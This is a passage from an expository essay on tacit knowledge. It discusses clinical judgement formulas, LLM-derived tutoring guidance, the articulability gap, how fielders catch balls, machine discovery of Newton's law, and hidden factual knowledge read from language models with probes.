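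A formula that copies a clinician's judgements can outperform her because it follows her general policy without her departures from it. She may judge the same profile differently on Monday and on Friday because she is tired or has just seen a very ill patient, while the formula always gives the same answer.

Some of those departures may be insights that the formula cannot express, so it is worth working out when discarding them helps. Let $R$ be the correlation between the clinician's judgements and the formula's, $r_f$ the correlation between the formula and the truth, and $c$ the correlation between her departures and the truth. Then her own correlation with the truth is

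$$r_{\text{clinician}} = R\,r_f+\sqrt{1-R^2}\;c .$$

If her departures are pure noise, $c$ is zero and she does worse than the formula by a factor of $R$. In general, the formula wins whenever

$$c< r_f\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{1+R}} .$$

Suppose that $R$ is 0.8 (an invented figure) and $r_f$ is 0.31. The clinician then predicts better than the formula only if her departures from it correlate with the truth at more than about 0.10. She may have insight into unusual patients and still predict worse than the formula, because her inconsistency reduces her accuracy more than her insight improves it.

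Dawes and Corrigan tried formulas with random weights, making sure only that each questionnaire score counted in the right direction. On the same patients, these did almost as well as Goldberg's formulas, with a correlation of 0.30, and equal weights did better, at 0.34. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining sensible information consistently. The clinicians could easily have said what that information was, so Goldberg's result does not show that he had extracted their tacit knowledge.

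### Polanyi's paradox

In a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor called the difficulty of writing down such judgements Polanyi's paradox. Programmers can automate a task if they can specify its steps, but people do many tasks without knowing them. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced so many bookkeepers and production workers in the middle of the pay scale. Managers and designers at the upper end, and cleaners and cooks at the lower end, kept doing work that nobody knew how to specify.

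Learning from examples avoids the need for experts to state their rules. If thousands of people can label pictures of chairs correctly, a training procedure can adjust a network until its labels match theirs, and nobody has to say what makes something look like a chair. Strong Go players often can't explain why a move is good, but in 2016 the program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The obstacle to automation that Autor described has become much weaker since he wrote.

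Even after training, however, a machine that does the task as well as the person can't explain to an apprentice how to do it, and neither can the person. The soybean program at least produced rules that a pathologist could read and dispute, whereas a large network produces billions of weights. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that tacit knowledge can't be written down at any length. That seems too strong if writing it down includes giving instructions that a machine can follow, since the weights and the arithmetic already do this. The claim is more plausible for instructions that people can understand.

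### Guidance written from tutors' replies

A language model can learn from examples and write sentences, so it might be able to turn an expert's behaviour into written advice. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing collection of short online conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's alternative. They gave 320 of these to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. It produced a list of eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking questions that lead the pupil to the error.

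The comparison was a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. The tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy and decides on the intention behind it, with a list of options at each step.

The team then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to receive different guidance or none. Each person wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies, and the experts' replies to the same mistakes, from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' scores fell below the experts' on average.

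| Guidance for the novices | Shortfall against experts (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.126 to 1.561 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.429 | −0.277 to 1.134 |
| GPT-4o, without seeing any conversations | 0.482 | −0.242 to 1.207 |
| GPT-4o, from 320 conversations | −0.088 | −0.784 to 0.607 |

The negative figure means that novices with the model's guidance scored very slightly higher than the experts. But the intervals are about 1.4 points wide, so the data don't show that the two groups are equal, and these novices could be clearly worse or clearly better than experts.

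The evidence that the model's guidance beat the guidance from interviews is stronger. The difference of 0.517 points is statistically significant (p < 0.01), even though the two intervals overlap. This can happen because the groups share some of the uncertainty. For example, if the experts wrote unusually poor replies to these mistakes, every group's shortfall would be smaller, but the effect would largely cancel out when comparing groups. The examples also seem to have mattered, since guidance that GPT-4o wrote without them did no better than the guidance from interviews.

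What the novices learned is less clear. Most of the advantage over the interview guidance came from the caring score, which was 0.818 points higher, while usefulness did not differ significantly. The model's list puts praise for effort in its second step, and about 60% of the replies from novices who used it opened with something like "Good try". The interview framework includes encouragement only as one option among many. An expert teacher could surely have said "start by praising the effort", so this looks more like an omission than like knowledge that can't be stated. The format may also have mattered, because a novice can follow an instruction more easily than choose from a list of options.

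The scores may also be biased, because GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and marked the results, and it may give higher scores to replies of the kind it recommends. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies too, and with its own guidance it outscored the expert teachers by 0.675 points. Cho and colleagues checked the scoring with another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, and found a similar pattern. They also had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 replies. These ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, but only at 0.54 for usefulness. The checks make it unlikely that the scores are arbitrary, but nobody measured whether any pupil learned more.

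The paper's title looks too bold for two other reasons. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall when it used general tutoring tips from university websites as when it used its own guidance, although its own guidance did better on usefulness. GPT-4o also wrote ten versions of the guidance, but the novices saw only one, so the result could partly reflect that list's wording.

### The articulability gap

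Cho and colleagues compared two written accounts, but researchers can also compare a written account with a model trained directly on the decisions. The *articulability gap* is how much better that model predicts a judgement than the best written criteria do. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap across 42 tasks in seven fields, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements. The judgements were decisions that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for.

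For each task they compared up to three kinds of predictor. The first used only programs, which can check, for example, whether code passes its tests. The second used both programs and written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for mathematics. A language model scored each text on each criterion, and another model combined the scores. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the decisions.

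They measured success by the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen winning text above a randomly chosen losing one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they counted only what lies above that:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{A_{\text{direct}}-A_{\text{written}}}{A_{\text{direct}}-0.5}.$$

| What the predictor had to predict | Written criteria | Direct training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers on a mathematics site | 0.632 | 0.644 | 8% |
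| Votes for answers on the same site | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Votes for jokes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Acceptance of papers at a conference | 0.668 | 0.777 | 39% |
| How often researchers cite a paper | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Votes for short stories | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |

Spangher and colleagues report gaps of 8 to 26% for mathematics. Their detailed results imply a gap of only about 5% for another mathematics task, on solutions to competition problems, so the range should start a little lower.

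Spangher and colleagues also make two statements about humour that look inconsistent but can both be true. They list it with fiction and peer review as a field in which written criteria capture only 61 to 85% of what the direct model predicts, and then call it highly articulable. The five humour tasks with usable figures range from about 68 to 96%, with an average of about 83%. This puts humour near the top of the less articulable group, well above peer review and only just below law. The average is rough because the 96% comes from a task about which jokes moderators removed, and the researchers consider the written criteria's score on that task unstable.

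There is a mathematical reason to expect a gap. Let $T$ be the standard by which a community judges, $D$ a collection of its past decisions, and $S$ any summary that somebody writes using only $D$. Write $I$ for the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A result known as the data processing inequality says that

$$I(T;S)\le I(T;D).$$

A summary of an expert's decisions adds no information for anyone who has the decisions, since they could write it themselves. Readers usually can't reconstruct the decisions from the summary alone. For example, a baker's log of a thousand loaves contains everything on a card based on it, along with details the card leaves out.

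The inequality concerns the information available, not how well a particular learner uses it, so a beginner may learn more from a one-page card than from the whole log. In one task, predicting an annual list of the best very short stories, the written criteria did slightly better than direct training (0.605 against 0.593). The language model that applies the criteria also uses knowledge from its own training. For example, one of the best criteria for jokes was how likely people are to share them, and a reader needs a good deal of unstated knowledge to judge that. Expert judgement counts as "articulable" here if it can be put into words that a capable language model can use, which is easier than putting it into words that a newcomer can use.

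A gap could also appear because the search missed some good criteria. To estimate what further searching would add, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology, where the rate at which traps catch new species indicates how many remain unseen. If searching has raised the written criteria's score by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of the latest proposals are new, then the undiscovered criteria should add at most

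$$G\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu},$$

provided that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. For story votes this leaves most of the gap in place. For four other tasks, including which news stories people read most, the undiscovered criteria could close it.

The direct model might also be using clues that have nothing to do with quality. On a question-and-answer site, for example, an answer's position on the page helps predict its votes. Spangher and colleagues tried to identify such clues and remove their influence. In a strict version of this test, the direct model still outperformed the written criteria in only three of 13 tasks, and in one of those the lead was within the noise. They consider the other ten results uninformative, because the method also removes real quality that goes along with a clue, as when longer stories are also better. That is reasonable, but it means the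 gap is well established for story votes and citations and less certain elsewhere.

Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Crowd votes had the largest gaps, and selections by editors or juries the smallest. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. There could also be a more mundane explanation: crowds respond to fashion and to what happens to be in front of them, and a direct model can learn such patterns without learning anything about taste.

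When the direct model and the written criteria disagree about which text people preferred, the direct model is usually right. It was right 4.4 times as often for citations and 1.4 times as often for accepted mathematics answers. So anyone who uses written criteria to select texts or train another model will lose some of what people value.

Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge. They define the gap as what one set of predictors fails to capture, and they support its connection with tacit knowledge only by ruling out other explanations. The results do not show that people hold the missing part the way a skilled person holds a skill. Two people who read texts with large gaps could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but turning their observations into criteria did little to close the gap. All the criteria came from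 existing guidelines or language models. The study did not ask any editors to write criteria, though an editor who has spent years choosing stories might write better ones.

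## Physical intuition and the laws behind it

A ball in flight follows a formula, so researchers can work out what information would lead a person to the ball, film her catching it, and compare the film with what she says she did. An editor's description of her own taste is harder to check, because nobody has a formula for a good short story.

### Running to catch a ball

Suppose that a ball travels forwards at a steady speed $u$, stays in the air for a time $T$ and comes down to the height it started from. If we ignore air resistance, then $t$ seconds after the throw its height is $\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)$, and it is still $u(T-t)$ short of the landing point. Someone standing at that point looks up at the ball at an angle $\alpha$, whose tangent is the height divided by the distance:

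$$\tan\alpha=\frac{\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)}{u\,(T-t)}=\frac{g\,t}{2u}.$$

The remaining time cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate until the ball arrives. The physicist Seville Chapman published this result in 1968. He also showed that it holds nowhere else: a catcher who stands a distance $d$ too far back sees

$$\tan\alpha=\frac{g\,t\,(T-t)}{2\,[\,u(T-t)+d\,]},$$

which rises at a constant rate only if $d$ is zero. (If she stands too near the thrower, $d$ is negative.)

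The ball travels horizontally at 15 metres a second for three seconds, so it lands 45 metres away. The table shows the tangent for three catchers, with $g$ taken as 9.8.

| Seconds after the throw | At the landing point | 5 m too near | 5 m too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 2.5 | 0.82 | 2.45 | 0.49 |

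The first catcher's tangent grows by about 0.16 every half-second. The second catcher's grows faster and faster as the ball goes over her head. The third catcher's grows more slowly, stops growing, and then falls to zero as the ball lands in front of her.

A moving catcher can use the same signal. If she runs towards the thrower at a constant speed $v$ that brings her to the landing point just in time, the gap between her and the ball is $(u+v)(T-t)$, and the tangent is $gt/[2(u+v)]$, which again rises steadily. So she can catch the ball without calculating where it will land. If the tangent's rise slows while she is running forwards, she should run faster, and if it speeds up, she should slow down.

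Air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by as much as 40%. Chapman's derivation doesn't hold with air resistance, but the rule still works if the catcher keeps adjusting her speed. When the ball drops to her eye level, its height above her eyes is zero. If the tangent is still positive at that moment, her distance from the ball must also be zero, so she has reached it.

McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, tested whether people do this. They filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a professional cricketer, running backwards or forwards for balls that a machine fired from 45 metres away. The acceleration of the tangent reliably differed from zero or drifted during the run in only three of the 42 successful catches they checked. Small departures in the other catches may have gone undetected, but they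 were too small to make the fielder miss.

The fielders sped up throughout long runs, and on short ones they sped up and then slowed down, rather than running at the constant speed Chapman had suggested. They were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to run. When the machine fired the ball higher, so that it took longer to reach much the same place, one fielder ran more slowly instead of getting there early and waiting. That is risky if you know where the ball will land, but it is what following the rule produces. The fielder seems to know how to get to the landing point without knowing where it is.

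### What catchers say they see

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people, all of whom thought themselves better than average at ball games, how they knew which way to run to catch a ball. Only one mentioned the angle of his gaze. He was a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer on the spot, and his theory of how he used the angle was wrong. Some of the others credited experience. The rest said they looked at where the ball reached its highest point, but a catcher facing the ball cannot see when it gets there, because her gaze keeps rising smoothly as the ball passes that point.

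The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for five kinds of throw. Most answered correctly for a ball that flies overhead or falls short. For a ball caught in front of the eyes, their average score was 28%, and most said that their gaze would go up and then down. It actually keeps rising, but more and more slowly, because the tangent of the angle rises steadily. In the example above, the gaze climbs 18 degrees in the first second, 15 in the next and 11 in the last. The students were as confident about this throw as about the others.

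In the third experiment, nine people caught balls while thinking about their gaze, and after each throw chose one of seven descriptions of how it had moved. On the catch closest to eye level, the film showed that everyone's gaze had risen throughout, but only one person chose correctly. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

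The six made a forgivable mistake, because the angle was changing slowly by then. Reed and colleagues reply that people use this signal to control their running at even steeper angles, so they must be able to detect it. That shows the signal affects their legs, but not that they could have noticed it by paying attention. The two who reported a drop are harder to explain away, because a catcher who ran in a way that produced that pattern would miss the ball.

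This is stronger evidence of tacit knowledge than most of the laboratory work on letter strings and simulated factories, because the researchers asked about the information that guides the action, included the correct answer among the options, and asked immediately after the catch. But the sample was very small, and the argument depends on the theory of catching being right. Researchers in the field broadly accept that theory for balls coming straight at the catcher but disagree about balls that go to one side.

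### Curved tubes and mental simulation

Fielders act correctly on a signal they misdescribe, but physical intuition can also be wrong. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and two colleagues showed university students drawings of curved tubes lying flat, seen from above. They asked the students to draw the path a metal ball would take after being shot through each tube. The ball goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways once it leaves the tube. Many students drew a path that kept curving. Over half of all the students, including many who had studied physics, made mistakes of this sort on the set of problems.

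McCloskey thought these students held a theory much like a medieval one, in which a moving object carries an impetus that gradually runs out. On this view, a curved tube would give the ball a curved impetus. The error sometimes affected what people did as well as what they drew. In a later experiment, some people who had to send a puck through a curved track swung it in an arc first, apparently expecting it to keep turning.

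People do not apply this theory consistently. In 1986 Mary Kaiser and colleagues found that some people who wrongly drew a curved path for the ball leaving the tube correctly drew a straight path for water leaving a curved hose. They probably remembered seeing a hose in use, but reasoned about the tube from a general idea of motion.

Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people make many quick physical judgements by running rough simulations in their heads. To model how someone judges whether a tower of blocks will fall, their program shifts the blocks slightly at random, because people see positions imprecisely, and then works out what gravity would do. It repeats this $k$ times and uses the proportion of falls as its estimate:

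$$P(\text{fall})\approx\frac{\text{number of simulated towers that fall}}{k}.$$

The estimates matched people's average judgements well, and the program made some of the same errors. For example, when a tower is barely stable, most of the shifted copies fall over, and people also expect the real tower to fall. On this account, a person uses her knowledge of mechanics as she might run a program without being able to read its code.

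In experiments published in 2020, Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people physical scenes and asked how likely various outcomes were. People often rated two events happening together as more likely than one of those events alone. This is an objection to the simulation theory, because anyone counting simulated runs would find that every run with both events also includes the single event. Defenders of the theory can say that people answer verbal questions by some other method, and the curved tubes suggest that they sometimes do. But each exception reduces what the theory explains. Catching may be another exception, since the fielder's rule doesn't require predicting the ball's path.

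### From a network to a formula

A neural network trained on examples of motion can also predict well without containing a law that anyone can read. Symbolic regression is one way to look for such a law. A computer searches for both the form of an equation and the best constants, whereas in ordinary regression a person chooses the form and the computer finds only the constants.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey, Battaglia and colleagues applied the method to the solar system. They used NASA's data on the positions and velocities of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the model on the first thirty years and kept the last three for testing.

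They first fitted a network to the motion. One component of the network takes the displacement between two bodies and a number for each body, and returns a vector. The program adds up all the vectors acting on a body and divides by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusted the component's weights and the bodies' numbers until the accelerations matched the data. In this calculation, the vectors serve as forces and the numbers as masses.

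Second, the researchers isolated the component that produces the arrows and recorded its output for 500 cases they had not used in training. This gave them a table of inputs and forces without the complicating effects of the rest of the solar system.

Next, a program searched for a formula that reproduced the table. It could combine the masses, the displacement, the distance and constants by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and it tried more than a hundred million combinations. A long enough formula can fit almost anything, so the program rewarded each candidate for how much it reduced the error per extra symbol:

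$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{error of the previous, shorter formula}-\text{error of this one}}{\text{extra symbols}}.$$

For example, suppose that at distances of 1, 2 and 4 the forces are 16.1, 3.9 and 1.1 (invented numbers, with a little noise). The formula $16/r$ has a mean squared error of 8.41. The formula $16/(r\times r)$ uses two more symbols and cuts the error to 0.01, so it scores 4.2. The formula $17.6/(r\times r)-2/r+0.5$ fits all three points perfectly, but it uses six more symbols to remove the remaining error of 0.01, so it scores less than 0.002.

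The last step is to test the formula on new cases. At a distance of 8, the short formula in the example predicts a force of 0.25, while the long one predicts about 0.53, because it has fitted the noise. For the solar system the winning formula was

$$\vec F=-\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r ,$$

which is Newton's law of gravity. (The arrow $\vec r$ has length $r$, so the force falls off as $1/r^2$.) Over the three test years, this formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted away from the true orbits after some months. The researchers then put the formula in place of the network component and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error in the masses from about 9.1% to 1.6%.

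Unlike the network, the formula is an explanation that people can check. Anyone can use it to calculate an orbit or test it on a distant galaxy that the network's training data did not cover.

However, Lemos and colleagues had already supplied a good deal of Newton's physics. The division by mass is his second law. They also made the force on one body equal and opposite to the force on the other, which is his third. They rotated the data at random so that the network would learn that no direction in space is special, and their search favoured short formulas. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, had described an earlier version of the method and pointed out that the parts of this kind of network correspond to forces and their addition. The machine still had to discover how the force depends on mass and distance. That is a real discovery to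 make from raw orbits, but Newton also had to come up with the framework.

### Accurate orbits without a force law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave their network almost none of this help. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. The network learned to predict the next symbols. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that every planet would stay where it was.

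The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. Someone who understood orbits through Newton's laws would need only a few examples to see what the new numbers meant. The network predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly, even though it had seen the true values at 1% of the points. When they trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law all five times, so symbolic regression could find the law when the predictions were good enough.

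Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs different laws for different samples, but the formulas alone don't show this. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if no short law fits a set of predictions, chance largely determines which odd formula it returns. It is safer to conclude that no short law describes the network's forces. A broader test that didn't use formulas supports this. The researchers retrained the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and it often gave different answers for orbits where these values were nearly the same.

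They also tried three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. These models could all have stated Newton's law if asked, so they had the explicit knowledge but failed to recognise where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

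The two studies differ in what the researchers built in.

| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Numbers, as displacements between bodies | Symbols with no built-in order |
| What the network predicts | Acceleration | The next position |
| Force | One component, the same for every pair | No component set aside for it |
| Mass | One adjustable number per body | No number set aside for it |
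| Newton's second and third laws | Built in | Absent |

They also used different data and different networks, so the comparison cannot show which assumption mattered most.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the missing assumptions by adding a few at a time. They began with the symbols. The network starts with no information about which intervals are close together and has to learn this from the data. When they examined the network Vafa's team had released, they found it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, and a network that cannot represent distances accurately can hardly work out a force that depends on them.

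They therefore trained new networks on coordinates written as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the networks learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs.

The decisive change was in how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give

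$$\vec r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}}-\vec r_{\text{before}}+\vec a\,(\Delta t)^2 .$$

Without any force, the planet would repeat its last step, and the acceleration $\vec a$ is the correction to that step. A network that has only the last two positions must therefore compute something equivalent to the acceleration. A network that has the last hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why the orbits are ellipses.

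To see which method each network used, Liu and colleagues looked for weighted sums of its internal activations that matched the force or the dimensions of the ellipse. In the network given two positions, they could read off the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match), but the dimensions less well (about 0.9). In the network given a hundred positions, they could read off the dimensions better than the force.

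This is a good explanation of why a network might predict orbits without using forces, but it does not overturn the earlier result. The new networks learned from a simpler set of orbits around a sun of fixed mass, and the main tests did not repeat the retraining on forces that had revealed the first network's shortcomings. Finding a quantity in the activations also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

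Someone also has to know what to look for. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports that a different kind of network captured the dynamics of gravity using mixtures of a body's distance and the rate at which that distance changes. Researchers who know the theory can recognise such a mixture, but this would be much harder in a new field. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their own networks contain the force but do not produce an equation for it.

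They describe the restriction to recent positions as a minimal assumption, since it requires only that the future depend on the present state and not on a long history. But the choice of exactly two positions comes from knowing that forces determine accelerations, which is most of Newton's second law. The networks with longer histories made better predictions, so a researcher who did not know the law and chose by accuracy would have ended up with Kepler's ellipses.

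## Whether a machine can know more than it can tell

Liu and colleagues could read the force on a planet from a network's activations, but the network could output only positions. A language model can output sentences, so we can ask whether it knows things that it does not or cannot put into words. The answer depends on what "tacit knowledge" means, and linguists and philosophers of language use the term differently from Polanyi.

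### Knowing a grammar

An English speaker who hears "John is easy to please" understands that other people please John. If she hears "John is eager to please", she understands that John does the pleasing. The sentences look alike, and most speakers can't state a rule that separates them. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who made such pairs famous, argued in 1965 that speakers have tacit knowledge of the rules of their grammar.

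Polanyi's skier was intensely aware of much of what he relied on, but a speaker is not aware of grammatical rules at all and cannot discover them by shifting her attention. Chomsky attributed the rules to her because they would explain what she says and understands.

W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many different sets of rules fit the same sentences, so if a speaker conforms to all of them and can state none, there is no reason to say she knows one set rather than another. Gareth Evans answered with a language of just 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates, as in "Ann runs". Someone could understand it by having a separate piece of knowledge for every sentence (100 in all) or for every word (20 in all), and she would understand each sentence the same way either way. But an injury that destroyed one piece would take away only one sentence if she had a piece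 for each sentence, and ten if she had a piece for each word. So evidence about what causes her understanding can show which rules she has, even when her ordinary behaviour can't.

Tacit knowledge in this sense is an internal state that causes a pattern of behaviour and that we can describe as knowing a rule. The definition does not mention consciousness, so a machine might qualify. Evans doubted that such states are beliefs, because a belief can serve many purposes. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy, but she uses her tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule only to speak and understand.

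### One mechanism for one fact

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, starts from three conditions that the philosopher Martin Davies set in 1990 for saying that a network tacitly knows a rule. In plain words, they are:

1. The network's inputs and outputs mean something.
2. When several inputs lead to their outputs in accordance with the same rule, a single mechanism inside the network is responsible for all of them.
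3. Those inputs share some feature inside the network, and this feature sets the mechanism going.

The second condition excludes mere memorising. A network might store "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to Paris" as two unrelated strings. Such a network would complete both sentences correctly but would not tacitly know where the tower is.

Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from the pattern in "drinking coffee". If the patterns share no feature, nothing can set off the same mechanism each time.

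Budding replies that similar patterns are enough. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this lets the model process similar inputs in the same way. Her case may be stronger than she makes it for single words, because in most current models a word starts with the same list wherever it appears, and the context changes it only in later layers. She needs the claim that similar patterns are enough mainly for paraphrases.

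For the second condition, she relies on an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They located where an early language model, GPT-J, seemed to store a fact about the Eiffel Tower, and changed its weights so that its answers placed the tower in Rome. The answers also changed when the question was worded differently, while answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. The edit resembles Evans's imaginary injury, and its effect is what we would expect if a single mechanism produced all the answers about the tower's location.

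The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Some edits failed to carry over, and some affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well, so an edit can succeed without changing the place where the model stores the fact. Davies's conditions may also be too easy to meet. A pocket calculator has one circuit for adding, and its digits stand for numbers, so by those conditions it would seem to have tacit knowledge of addition. Budding leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word for such states.

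Budding's example also does little to show that a machine knows more than it can tell, since GPT-J could state where the Eiffel Tower is. She calls the knowledge tacit because an engineer can't simply read it off the weights. She makes a reasonable case that language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but a system can have that kind of knowledge and still be able to express it.

### Where the knowledge comes from

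In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that the intelligence lies in the people whose words a model learns from. They also argue that new science develops mostly in conversation among small groups of specialists, and that only part of it is ever published. A model trained on text should therefore handle settled science well and do badly with work that specialists are still debating.

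Collins and Thorne's main example is a paper that Collins once sent to several gravitational-wave physicists. It attacked the standard design of detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one reader granted that it looked professional, but the physicists decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, they recognised something about the style, and they thought the time for papers against relativity had passed. Collins and Thorne think that scientists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to each other.

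A model could find some of these clues in print, such as the author's record or how often the journal's authors cite each other. Collins and Thorne answer that it would still be hard to know how much self-citation is too much. They also count emails between colleagues as conversation, and a laboratory could let a model read those. They claim only that models "cannot or do not currently" have access to such conversation, which is easier to defend than a claim that models never could.

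Collins and Thorne also discuss the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant is then more likely to win by switching to the third. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT an altered version, which it got wrong. About a year later, language models got it right. The two attribute this to what people had written in the meantime, or to corrections that developers made by hand, and deny that the models had become better at reasoning. When they invented another version, a panel of models gave very different answers from a panel of people. Collins and Thorne expect that difference to disappear in the same way.

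This explanation is hard to refute because its supporters can attribute a model's failure to a lack of human understanding and a later success to borrowing from humans. A better test would use new puzzles every year and keep them unpublished. If models' scores still kept rising, discussion of the old puzzles would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois (2026)* presents Collins and Thorne as replying to Budding, but both sides could be right. A model might store a fact in one mechanism and still have got it entirely from people. Where the knowledge came from does not settle whether the model has it now, since a student who learnt all her chemistry from textbooks still knows chemistry.

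### Right answers that never come out

Hidden knowledge is information that can be read from a model's internal state but is not expressed in its outputs. To measure it, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked three language models roughly 1,700 short factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, with some randomness, which produced a list of right and wrong answers.

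They measured knowledge by whether a score puts right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

External scores use only the model's probabilities of producing particular words. One is the probability of producing the answer, another adjusts this for the answer's length, and a third is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a *probe*, a simple program that the researchers trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations as it processes the question and answer together.

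For example, the model Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of replying "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
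| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although Gemma would usually have answered "BMW".

On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than the best external score's, so an external $K$ of 0.5 would correspond to an internal $K$ of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because it was fairly good at judging answers it was given, even when it was unlikely to produce them. People show a similar gap between recognising an answer and recalling it.

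For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts probably has less than about a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one attempt. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers counted only questions on which the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the added answer a probability below 1%.

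This limits the gain from asking a model repeatedly and picking the best reply. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

These hidden facts are easy to put into words, as the answer "Volvo Buses" shows. The model's failure to produce it is more like having a name on the tip of one's tongue than being unable to explain a skill. The models were small by current standards, so larger ones may have different gaps.

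### What the probe adds

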